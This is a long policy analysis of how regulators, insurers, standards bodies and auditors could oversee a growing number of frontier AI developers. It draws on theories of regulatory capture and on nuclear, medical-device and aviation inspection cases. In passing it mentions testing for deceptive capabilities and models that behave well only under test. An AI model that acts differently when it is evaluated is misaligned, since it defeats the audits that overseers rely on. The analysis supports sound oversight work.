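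AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, under which an insurer loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, its insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year and has to charge at least that much. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected payout falls to $1 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to spend $1.5 million on an audit that shows whether the developer has those safeguards.

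Insurance works less well for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion in damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss and has little financial reason to worry about the rest. A single flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers have few past accidents to base prices on. The legal position is also not yet clear. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when buying from frontier AI companies.

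Insurers and private regulators would have to hire from the same small pool of auditors. They could pay more than a government, which would attract more people to auditing over time, but in the short run much of the hiring would just move auditors between employers. Neither system would easily reach a foreign developer with no assets or customers in the country.

### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under government supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.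 Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their version would have less government backing than the one Hassabis proposed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would reportedly set standards for testing and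 incident reports and certify outside auditors, but nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

A shared body could save a good deal on standards and test suites, since developers and auditors could use the same ones instead of each building their own. Its reviews of new models would be harder to scale. If six companies each released four models a year and every review took 30 days, the body would have about two reviews under way at a time. With sixty companies it would have about twenty, and releases would have to wait unless it had ten times the staff or much faster tests.

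The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators with companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends funding the standards only from neutral sources and using industry money for shared testing tools. It warns that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be a major target for spies, and that allied governments may be reluctant to accept its standards.

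Good tests won't help much if a developer can ignore the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to report failures to the people affected, and a rule that developers must fix the problems it finds. She pointed to the limits of third-party assessment in finance and aviation, where regulators also delegate some of their checks.

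Rubio-Licht also reports a proposal by Elon Musk for leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. An advantage is that each new developer would bring its own testers. But if every developer tested every other, n developers would need n × (n − 1) assessments, or 30 for six developers and 380 for twenty. If each tested only three rivals, twenty developers would need 60. Companies may not want to show a competitor an unreleased model, and the competitor would have a commercial reason to find faults that delay it.

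### If the number of developers rises tenfold

The approaches save money on quite different things.

| Approach | Cost it reduces | Developers it misses | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold | Audits and release reviews | Those that reach an older but still dangerous capability | Needs new laws and reliable compute figures |
| Spending trigger | Audits and the search for developers | Those that build dangerous models cheaply | Part of the pending FRONTIER Act |
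| Inspection tiers | Up to two-thirds of audits | Lower-tier developers between audits | Long used in accounting, would need adapting for AI |
| Automated checks | Monitoring and release reviews | Those whose models behave well only under test | Usable for routine checks, weaker for deep audits |
| Compute monitoring | The search for developers | Efficient developers and those using chips outside the scheme | Notification is feasible, but checks in the chips may be years away |
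| Country certification | Duplicate audits and international supervision | Those in uncertified countries | A proposal |
| Private regulators | Public spending on audits | Those that find a lenient regulator or stay abroad | A pilot in Connecticut |
| Mandatory insurance | Public spending on audits | Those whose worst accident would far exceed their cover | A proposal |
| Industry body | Shared standards and tests | Companies that don't join | Launch planned by early 2027 |

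The next table estimates the person-years of auditing needed each year if the number of developers rises from twenty to two hundred. The estimates assume that six developers stay in a top tier and that software flags 17% of the rest, the same share it flagged at 80% detection. They exclude the cost of the software and of supervising the auditors.

| Approach | 20 developers | 200 developers |
|---|---|---|
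| Audit everyone every year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Audit six every year and the rest every three years | 53 | 353 |
| Audit six every year and the rest only if software flags them | 42 | 195 |
| Audit six every year and nobody else | 30 | 30 |

Narrowing the scope is the only approach here that keeps the amount of auditing flat, but it leaves 194 developers without an audit. That could be acceptable for dangers that come only from the newest models, but it is a poor choice for biological weapons. Tiers still reduce the work, but they would require 353 person-years, which is probably more than the field can supply soon. Software screening looks more feasible, even with random checks. Auditing 20 randomly chosen unflagged developers would add 100 person-years, bringing the total to 295.

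Compute monitoring and country certification could still work with ten times as many developers, because the number of cloud companies and countries won't grow tenfold too, but neither replaces an audit. Private regulators and insurers would solve much of the funding problem but not the shortage of auditors. An industry body's tests would remain useful for two hundred developers, but its 30-day reviews would need far more staff.

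The most promising combination is probably yearly audits for the biggest spenders, software and random audits for everyone else, and reports from cloud companies to help find newcomers. Governments could build most of this with existing methods if they can access the smaller developers' models. It would still depend heavily on the software's detection rate, which random audits would measure only slowly. If the software detected 40% of faulty developers, twenty random audits among the two hundred developers would find only one or two of those it missed.

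## Life-cycle models of regulation

Many political scientists have argued that how well a regulator does its job changes over time, which the compliance examples didn't account for. In their best-known theory, an agency starts out vigorous and ends up serving the industry it oversees, even if the number of companies never changes. If this is right, oversight of AI could weaken over time even if regulators hire enough auditors to keep up with new developers.

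### Bernstein's four stages

The political scientist Marver Bernstein set out the theory in his 1955 book, *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. He was writing about American bodies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. He divided a commission's life into gestation, youth, maturity and old age.

During gestation, people campaign, often for many years, for a law to regulate an industry that has angered them. In its youth, the commission created by the law has energetic staff who want to take on the industry, but they lack experience, their powers are vague, and the companies have better lawyers. In maturity, the commission settles into procedures and precedents, and its staff care more about getting on with the companies they deal with every day. In old age, it does little that is new and mostly protects the companies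 already in the business.

This decline happens mainly because the public loses interest while the industry stays involved. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) describes how the reform movement fades once it has its law, so politicians can no longer win votes by defending strict regulation. Only the industry still rewards them, and they let it take over the agency. For example, farmers' movements fought for the Interstate Commerce Commission, but by the 1920s and 1930s it was protecting established carriers from competition by the new trucking industry.

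### How repeated dealings make capture easier

Fading attention explains why politicians stop resisting capture, but a company still has to win over the regulator. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models how an interest group does this through repeated dealings with an agency. A regulator who goes easy on a company in return for a favour can't sue if the favour never comes, so each side keeps its word only if it expects to gain from further deals.

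A simple example shows why repetition matters. Suppose a lenient decision is worth v to a company, which promises the regulator a favour worth w in return. The company values the next decision at a fraction δ of the present one. If it breaks its promise, it saves w but loses all future deals, each worth v − w. It keeps the promise if

w ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × (v − w)

which simplifies to

w ≤ δv

If leniency is worth $20 million and δ is 0.9, the company can credibly promise up to $18 million. If the two sides will never meet again, δ is zero and no promise is credible.

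A regulator may come to trust a company's promises more as their relationship ages. A new regulator who sees only a 20% chance that the company will keep its word values the $18 million promise at $3.6 million. After years of small favours, that chance might seem closer to 80%, which would make the same promise worth $14.4 million. In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome depends on what the politicians, the regulator and the company know, and on how patient each of them is.

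The politicians can respond by paying the regulator more for reporting violations or by limiting its discretion. If the law settles most questions in advance, so that a lenient decision is worth only $4 million, the largest credible promise falls from $18 million to $3.6 million. As capture gets easier, politicians have more reason to replace the regulator's judgement with fixed rules. The resulting agency may resemble one in Bernstein's old age, following procedure and rarely showing initiative, but here the rigidity is a defence against capture. This defence has a serious drawback in AI, where an auditor bound to a fixed list of tests could miss a danger that nobody had foreseen.

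Companies often reward lenient regulators by hiring them later. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a company has to hide a bribe but can hire a former regulator openly, which shows current regulators that it rewards leniency. No explicit deal is necessary, so there may be no evidence for an investigator to find. In the model, this works only if the company is patient and deals with the agency repeatedly.

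De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban to stopping all regulators from joining the industry. Regulators could take a job with the company only if they had reported evidence against it. For AI, this would keep more experienced people available than a four-year ban on everyone, but it would be unfair to an auditor who honestly found nothing wrong. De Chiara and Schwarz also assume that regulators can't invent evidence. If auditors can, one who wanted a job at a developer might add a minor criticism to the report to qualify.

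Treating the principal as one decision-maker is also a simplification. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, describe government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and limited ability to commit itself. In American AI policy, a state legislature could promise auditors strong protection and Congress could override that promise two years later. Auditors who expected this would have less reason to turn down a developer's favours.

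### Ageing without an industry to blame

An organisation can also grow rigid without any outside pressure. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) applies a life-cycle model to "bureaus", large organisations whose output mostly isn't sold in a market. Its examples include the US State Department, the University of California and the Chinese Communist army. As bureaus age, they become more efficient, write more rules and take on more functions, but they also resist change and give more priority to preserving themselves than to doing their work well.

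The mix of staff explains part of this. Downs's "zealots" are devoted to a particular policy, "climbers" want power and promotion, and "conservers" want security. In later versions of the theory, zealots and climbers dominate a young agency and conservers dominate an old one. Inertia can still be rational, because changing the habits of a large organisation takes a lot of effort.

The theory fits only some of the organisations that oversee AI. A private audit firm sells its work, so it isn't a bureau. The US government's AI testing center probably isn't one either, because Downs requires a bureau to be so large that its leaders personally know fewer than half the staff. Downs also says that older bureaus have learned to do their jobs more efficiently, an advantage that Bernstein's version plays down. An AI regulator might be less adventurous in its tenth year than in its first but better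 at finding faults.

International regimes often have no central agency whose aging a life-cycle model could describe. In *Regime dynamics*, Young (1982) treats regimes as social institutions that can arise spontaneously, through negotiation or because a powerful actor imposes them. Once established, they change because of internal contradictions, shifts in power or outside forces such as new technology. None of these pressures depends directly on a regime's age.

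*Institutional Dynamics* (Young, 2010) uses five case studies of environmental regimes, from climate change to the northern fur seal, to illustrate five patterns. A regime can develop steadily, change in sudden bursts, stall early, turn to a different purpose or collapse. The pattern depends on how well the regime's internal features, such as flexibility, monitoring and funding, fit the problem and the surrounding political conditions. Bernstein's sequence from youth to old age is at most one of several possible histories. An AI agreement with good monitoring but no way to add new developers might work well at first and then stall because it couldn't adapt as the industry changed.

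### Tests of the sequence

The life cycle is hard to test because its stages are vague. Bassein and Schulman (1985), in *Modelling the growth (and decline) of federal agencies and programs*, complain that the stages have no specified length and no objective measurements to identify them by. Researchers often infer that an agency is in old age from its favouritism towards the industry, and then explain the favouritism by its old age. Bassein and Schulman also mention agencies that don't fit the pattern, such as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which seemed captured at birth, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Federal Trade Commission, which became more active again later in life.

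Six years after his book, Bernstein himself called for better evidence. He wrote in *The Regulatory Process* that the idea of industries capturing their regulators "gains some credence partly by repetition" and that detailed studies were rare.

Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, tested the life-cycle theory on the complete histories of eight agencies. As the agencies aged, they didn't necessarily lose political support, and they became neither more rigid nor more captured by industry. This is fairly strong evidence against a universal law of ageing, because the study didn't just pick out a bad period. But eight agencies are too few to show that ageing never does damage.

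The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians gradually replace discretion with rules. If they had done so successfully, the agencies should have become more rigid while avoiding capture. Perhaps capture was never a serious threat to these agencies, or the politicians didn't respond to it.

Weingast compared the life cycle with two rival theories. The "cartel-by-design" theory holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, so an agency serves producers from the start. In Weingast's own "political cycles" model, an agency helps the public as long as regulation affects how people vote. It turns towards the industry when voters lose interest, but it can turn back if their interest returns. A study that finds an old agency favouring its industry can't show which theory is right, because all three are consistent with that finding.

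To get around this, Weingast looked at budgets. He argued that an agency needs more money to benefit an unorganised group, such as consumers, than to benefit an organised industry, so the budget Congress sets should show whom it wants the agency to help. He applied the test to consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. The political cycles model fit best in every case except food and drugs, where none of the theories fit.

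Weingast calls the results tentative, and some of the budget histories are short for a theory about whole lifetimes. The series for the consumer product agency covers only three fiscal years. Budgets are also indirect evidence, since Congress may cut an agency's money for reasons unrelated to whom it serves. Still, the model allows for revival, which is an advantage over Bernstein's sequence, where an agency cannot recover from old age. The possibility of revival also makes public attention more useful to track than a regulator's age.

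### Whether old agencies are safe

Researchers have better data on when agencies end than on whether industries capture them. Downs thought that established bureaus rarely end. Lewis tested this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), using 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of the period, 251 of them (59%) no longer existed. The paper gives 62%, which doesn't match its own count. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the average termination rate was 3.8% a year. At a constant rate, half of any group of agencies would disappear in about 18 years.

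Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of agency termination. The risk rises when an agency's opponents gain power. But an agency's work can continue after it is terminated. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it moved the commission's remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

The rate isn't constant, however. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested the claim that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and gets safer every year. They argue that politicians don't know at first whether an agency is any good and learn mostly from failures, which are rare. Because abolishing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, politicians tend to wait for more evidence. The risk of abolition should therefore start low, rise as evidence accumulates and fall again for the agencies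 that survive.

The data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 fit this pattern, with the risk of termination highest about five years after creation. Agencies were less likely to be terminated when the deficit was high or when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. An AI office that opened in 2027 would be at greatest risk around 2032.

A government can influence an agency's chances of survival through the agency's legal design. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) examines 63 federal bodies created between 1933 and 1936 under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. All were created during the same economic crisis and under the same governing party, so those conditions can't explain why some lasted longer than others. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, few ended in middle age, and 16 were still operating in 2007.

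| Origin of the body | Number | Average life by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by a law | 25 | 36.9 years |
| Not created by a law | 38 | 22.8 years |
| Created by executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 years |

The averages understate the eventual lifespan of bodies that still existed, and a group of eight is small. Boin and colleagues also found that the effects of design change over time, so a good initial design doesn't protect a body forever. Political turnover explains less here than in Lewis's data, because 83% of the New Deal bodies that disappeared did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress.

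These survival studies provide little evidence about Bernstein's main claim, because an industry may defend a captured agency for decades and attack a strict one until it is abolished. They do undermine the idea that regulators simply grow old and stay. Together with the studies of capture, they suggest that the life cycle can happen when attention fades and relationships with the industry become close, but they don't support using an agency's age to predict how well it works.

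AI regulators seem at least as likely to become too close to the industry in their early years as in old age. Bernstein observed in 1961 that when a technology is new and changing quickly, it is hard to separate regulating an industry from promoting it. Atomic Energy Commission staff had to work closely with reactor companies because nobody had settled what a safe reactor required. AI auditors are in much the same position, and the federal testing center's name, which includes both "Standards" and "Innovation", suggests a similar mix of roles. The center could become too close to the industry without first going through a vigorous youth.

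### What changes when the industry grows

Most of these theories do not model changes in the number of companies. De Chiara and Schwarz, for example, model a single company, and the usual account of the life cycle treats an industry as one well-organised group. A growing number of developers could weaken a regulator by spreading its inspections more thinly, but it could also make the regulator harder to capture.

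Bernstein's 1961 article is an early comparison of a regulator that oversaw few companies with one that oversaw many. At the time, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) licensed vaccines from a small number of drug companies, and its staff knew them well. The FDA regulated thousands of firms, including some that it couldn't easily identify and some that had never dealt with a regulator. Bernstein judged that the NIH was more effective and that its companies were more likely to understand and follow the rules.

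The comparison suggests that large numbers make enforcement harder, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Bernstein attributed the difference partly to the NIH controlling products where companies made them, while the FDA controlled their distribution. He also said the interests of the NIH and its companies were closely aligned. That can be harmless when nobody wants to sell an unsafe vaccine, but it could make a regulator slow to notice when a company's interests diverge from the public's.

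The argument that more companies make capture harder starts with the cost of lobbying. Suppose a weaker rule would be worth $60 million to an industry and a campaign for it would cost $5 million. With six equal companies, each would gain $10 million, so any one would pay for the campaign alone. With twenty, each would gain only $3 million, so it would need others to contribute. Each company would also prefer to let its rivals pay.

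This argument holds only if the total gain is fixed, as when companies share the profits of a protected market. Weaker safety rules usually save each developer its own costs. If avoiding an audit would save each developer $1.5 million, four of them could fund the $5 million campaign and still gain, whether the industry had six developers or sixty. A larger industry would have more potential contributors and more to gain in total. One very large developer might also gain enough to fund the whole campaign itself, so the argument is weak in an industry as unequal as AI.

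New developers may make the industry harder to organise because they want different things. A company that releases its model weights has little interest in rules written for closed models, and a start-up may oppose a costly requirement that its larger rivals welcome. Even among the leaders, Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts bill. A regulator that hears conflicting arguments from developers is less likely to mistake one company's view for the whole industry's, though hearing them all takes more time.

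Developers can capture individual auditors without organising. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a study of US patent examiners by Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The pattern appeared even though examiners dealt with many of these firms, at least 21 of which filed more than 1,000 applications each over 15 years. A large AI industry could have the same problem if auditors learned from their colleagues' careers that lenient reports led to good jobs.

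Less frequent inspections encourage developers to cheat, but they also make it harder for a developer to build a corrupt relationship with an inspector. A regulator that can carry out 20 inspections a year can inspect each of 20 developers every year, but each of 100 developers only once in five years. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.9, a developer values a deal five years away at 0.9^5, or 59%, of one today. The largest favour it can credibly promise for $20 million of leniency therefore drops from $18 million under yearly inspections to $11.8 million under five-yearly ones.

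That protection is fragile. A lenient report that keeps inspectors away for the next five years may be worth much more than $20 million to the developer, which can then promise more in return. And where developers hire their own auditors, as in Illinois, each audit firm sees its client every year, so growth in the number of developers would not weaken those relationships unless a public body assigned the auditors.

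Having more participants is a clearer disadvantage when developers or countries have to agree on rules. Young notes that a negotiated settlement rapidly becomes harder to reach as the group grows. Six parties can form 15 pairs, each with its own possible dispute, and twenty can form 190. A regime that was easy to negotiate among a few companies could therefore become hard to amend when new entrants make changes necessary.

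Politicians may also blame the regulator for failures that increase only because there are more developers. Suppose every developer has a 5% chance of a public safety failure each year. Six developers would have about one failure every three years, and twenty would have about one a year, even if the regulator and the average developer were as careful as before. In Carpenter and Lewis's account, politicians learn about an agency from failures like these. If they counted failures without allowing for the number of developers, they might abolish a regulator that was doing its job. But Weingast's model suggests that frequent incidents could keep voters interested and protect a good regulator from being forgotten.

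### Telling ageing from overload

A regulator can decline because it is ageing or because it is overloaded. An ageing regulator does worse work over time even though its inspectors' workloads have not grown, perhaps because the public has lost interest, auditors have grown close to developers or the organisation resists change. Overload occurs when the work grows faster than the capacity to do it, and it can happen in a regulator's first year.

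An overloaded agency can look like an ageing one. Downs proposed as a "law" that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the agency's capacity. The agency then discourages people with delays, long forms and demands for favours in return. An AI regulator with a backlog, a great deal of paperwork and few completed cases might therefore have too many developers to oversee, even if it looks like an agency in old age.

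Comparing old and new agencies wouldn't separate the effects of age from those of workload, because industries often grow as their regulators age. Separating them requires cases where the two don't rise together, such as an old agency with a small workload.

| Observation | If ageing is the cause | If overload is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many developers enter the regime at once | Little immediate change in audit quality | Quality falls soon afterwards |
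| The number of developers stays flat for years | Quality still declines | Quality holds steady |
| The regulator hires and trains more staff | Little improvement | Backlogs shrink and quality recovers |
| Independent teams repeat some audits | Auditors miss most at developers they have known for years | Auditors miss most when they have had the least time |

Repeat audits would probably be the most informative, because they show what auditors missed as well as how many reports they finished. Suppose auditors miss 10% of serious faults when they have a new client and plenty of time. If they miss 30% with a familiar client and just as much time, familiarity is the likely cause. If they miss 30% with a new client and half the time, the cause is more likely to be workload. A public body would have to assign clients and caseloads at random, since audit firms might otherwise assign their most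 experienced auditors to the most difficult developers.

With twenty developers, each combination of old or new client and light or heavy caseload would contain only about five audits a year. Groups that small could easily differ by chance, so a regulator would need several years of results. It could get an answer sooner from short exercises in which auditors search for faults planted in a set of records. However, auditors would know the exercise wasn't real and might not show the leniency they would show a valued client.

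The two causes can also reinforce each other. An overloaded auditor may rely on a developer's own summary because there is no time to read the underlying records, and after a few years both sides expect this. More staff would then help less than they would have at the beginning. Conversely, a regulator that has grown too friendly with developers may stop asking for the budget it needs, so new developers will overload it sooner.

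Illinois will have trouble at first separating the effects of the regime's age from those of the number of developers, because its audit duty begins in 2028 and both may increase together. A change in the law would make this easier. For example, if legislators cut the revenue threshold from $500 million to $100 million, several developers might come into scope within a year. If independent teams then found that audits of the original developers had suddenly become worse, the auditors' workload would be a much better explanation than the regime being a year older.

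## How inspection regimes have changed as their workload grew

The fifth step in the argument about numbers is that a regime designed for a few developers must change or fail as more arrive. Older regimes for inspecting nuclear material, medical devices and aircraft offer some evidence, because each came to have more work than its old methods could handle. None collapsed, but each changed a great deal, often for reasons other than workload.

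### Nuclear safeguards on a flat budget

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The agency counts material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount under safeguards grew from 172,180 significant quantities at the end of 2010 (IAEA 2011) to 235,939 by 2023.

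| | 2010 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities | 172,180 | 235,939 | +37% |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,170 | 1,367 | +17% |
| Regular safeguards budget | €115 million | €162 million | +40% |
| The same budget in 2010 prices | €115 million | about €122 million | +6% |

The last row is adjusted for euro-area inflation of about 32%. The work grew faster than the funding, though the first row probably overstates the extra work, because over three-quarters of the 2010 material was plutonium in irradiated fuel or reactor cores, which inspectors can partly monitor with seals and cameras. The number of full nuclear facilities grew by only 7%, and the other new locations hold small amounts of material.

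The budget was tightest towards the end of this period. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, reports that the regular safeguards budget rose 12.5% between 2019 and 2023 while prices rose 17.6%, and that the IAEA increasingly had to freeze posts. Its safeguards staff fell from 875 in 2020 to 848 in 2023, while the number of checks it carried out in the field rose from 2,856 to 3,136. The pandemic disrupted travel in 2020, but the 2023 total was also higher than the 3,011 checks that the IAEA (2019) reported for 2018.

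Member governments chose to keep the budget flat. In 1998 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the State Department reconsider its support for this policy. According to the GAO, the executive branch did so and decided against making an exception for the agency. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes how the policy later changed from no growth after inflation to no growth at all, which amounts to a cut in real terms every year. Governments paid voluntarily for particular programmes they valued. Voluntary spending on safeguards rose from €18 million in 2010 to €28 million in 2023, but the agency can't use this money to fill the frozen posts.

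### From inspecting facilities to judging countries

For decades, the agency applied much the same checks to every facility of a given type. Canada, West Germany and Japan took up a large share of inspectors' time because they had large nuclear industries, even though few people suspected them of building a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings they had regularly visited, which their careful counts of declared material had not revealed.

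The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a country accepts it and the agency finds no sign of hidden nuclear material, the agency can reduce its routine checks, for example by verifying the used fuel at an ordinary reactor once a year instead of every three months. The agency later began to plan its work in each country around the ways that country could plausibly get a bomb, an approach it calls the state-level concept. By the end of 2018, it had such plans for 130 countries, which held 97% of the nuclear material in countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2019).

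In 2023, 100 of the 190 countries with safeguards agreements had little or no nuclear material and a protocol that suspended many of the usual requirements. Most of these countries had accepted a stricter version of the protocol that allows inspections. The system has tiers based on how much nuclear material a country has, how open it is, and its technical abilities.

The agency had reason to look for hidden activity because of Iraq, and to do fewer routine checks elsewhere because its budget was flat. The change would probably have happened even if the number of reactors had not grown. It also met political resistance. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, says Russia began questioning the agency's approach more assertively in 2012. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls the response to a 2013 report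 on the concept "decidedly vitriolic".

Some criticism was practical. American auditors complained in 2013 that the agency had not clearly defined how it would carry out or pay for the concept, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues write in *IAEA Safeguards* that the concept also made it harder for the agency to reach conclusions and evaluate its own effectiveness. It is much harder to tell whether analysts judged a whole country correctly than to check whether inspectors visited a reactor four times in a year, and a regulator that tailored its audits to each AI developer would have the same problem.

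The regime still functions in most of the world. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states in 2025. The most serious failure is in Iran. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, reports that inspectors could not visit the sites damaged in the June 2025 war, and that the IAEA no longer knew how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. More inspectors would not have solved this, because the agency lacked access.

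Findlay puts the cost of verifying Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement at €17.1 million a year, equal to about a tenth of the agency's regular safeguards budget. The number of countries or developers is a poor guide to the cost of oversight if a few of them need that much attention.

A flat budget also leaves little protection against late payments. In June 2026, the European Union expressed alarm that the International Atomic Energy Agency could fund its operations only until mid-August (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). More than half of the member states had not yet paid their contributions for the year.

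### Medical devices and the shortage of certifiers

The European Union's rules for medical devices are closer to the plans for AI audits, because manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that check them. These "notified bodies" need a government's approval to certify devices. The system lost much of its credibility in 2010, when French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had approved the company's quality system.

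In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices and for the notified bodies that certify them. Notified bodies had to apply for approval again, and devices already on sale needed new certificates. The rules created a lot of certification work while making it harder to qualify to do it, so a queue could form even if the number of manufacturers didn't grow.

The first notified body was approved under the new rules in January 2019. There were about 20 when the main rules took effect in May 2021 and 36 by late 2022. In December 2022, the European Commission told health ministers that 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules had expired or would expire by May 2024. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. The notified bodies roughly estimated that they would have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, less than a third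 of the number expiring.

Legislators had already postponed the start of the rules from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023, only ten weeks after the Commission proposed the change, they extended the deadline for old certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. A manufacturer could use the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September. These conditions made the extension more useful than a simple delay because manufacturers couldn't wait until 2027 to apply.

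The shortage was worse for diagnostic tests, such as those for infections. The new rules would raise the share of these tests that notified bodies had to check from about 8% to about 80%, but only six notified bodies had approval to do this work in October 2021. Legislators postponed the deadlines twice, and the last now falls at the end of 2029, twelve years after the law passed.

The extensions kept useful devices in hospitals, where a sudden shortage could have harmed patients. But they also left many products on sale under rules that legislators had judged too weak. Capacity grew to about 50 notified bodies for medical devices by 2025. In December 2025, the Commission proposed removing the five-year limit on certificates and basing later reviews on risk, which would permanently reduce repeat work.

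A shortage of certifiers caused most of these delays, although manufacturers also lobbied for them. Public money would not have fixed the shortage quickly, because manufacturers were already paying for certification. This supports the earlier argument that developers' fees can pay for AI audits without ensuring that there are enough auditors.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has long relied on qualified people in the industry to check much of the work. By 2004, according to the Government Accountability Office, these delegates carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. A 2005 rule allowed manufacturers to run units of these delegates, so Boeing could choose the employees who approved its designs on the government's behalf.

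Limited capacity was a major reason the FAA delegated this work. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA's entire safety branch had a budget of about $1.3 billion that year. Politics also contributed, because manufacturers wanted faster approvals and Congress repeatedly encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

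Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that about 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500, or one for every 33. In one simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's delegates knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

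The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing had presented the MCAS software as a change to an existing system, so it got less attention than a new system would have. FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. But in January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged that the delegation system was effective and recommended improving it.

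Both views have some support. Delegation had let a fairly small agency oversee a large industry for decades, and accidents on American passenger airlines killed only one passenger between March 2009 and the end of 2018. But the FAA could not correct the delegates' mistakes in a system it didn't understand. It needed enough of its own experts to recognise which parts of a design were new and dangerous, no matter how much of the checking Boeing did.

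In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. Congress passed a law in 2020 that required the FAA to approve individual delegates and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some certificates again, in alternate weeks. The FAA was able to take this work back from one company, but doing so across the whole industry would have been far harder.

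The White House accord on AI relies partly on a similar arrangement, in which each company's safety team checks its controls before the outside auditor does. If the auditor mostly reads the team's reports, it could miss a new danger, as the FAA did. It would be less likely to do so if it chose some controls to test directly, especially those the company describes as minor updates.

### AI oversight from 2023 to 2026

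In July 2023, seven American companies voluntarily promised the Biden White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. Congress had passed no law on the subject. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI inspired partly by the IAEA.

An executive order in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Only a handful of companies were near the threshold, so the government had hardly begun to face a large workload when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

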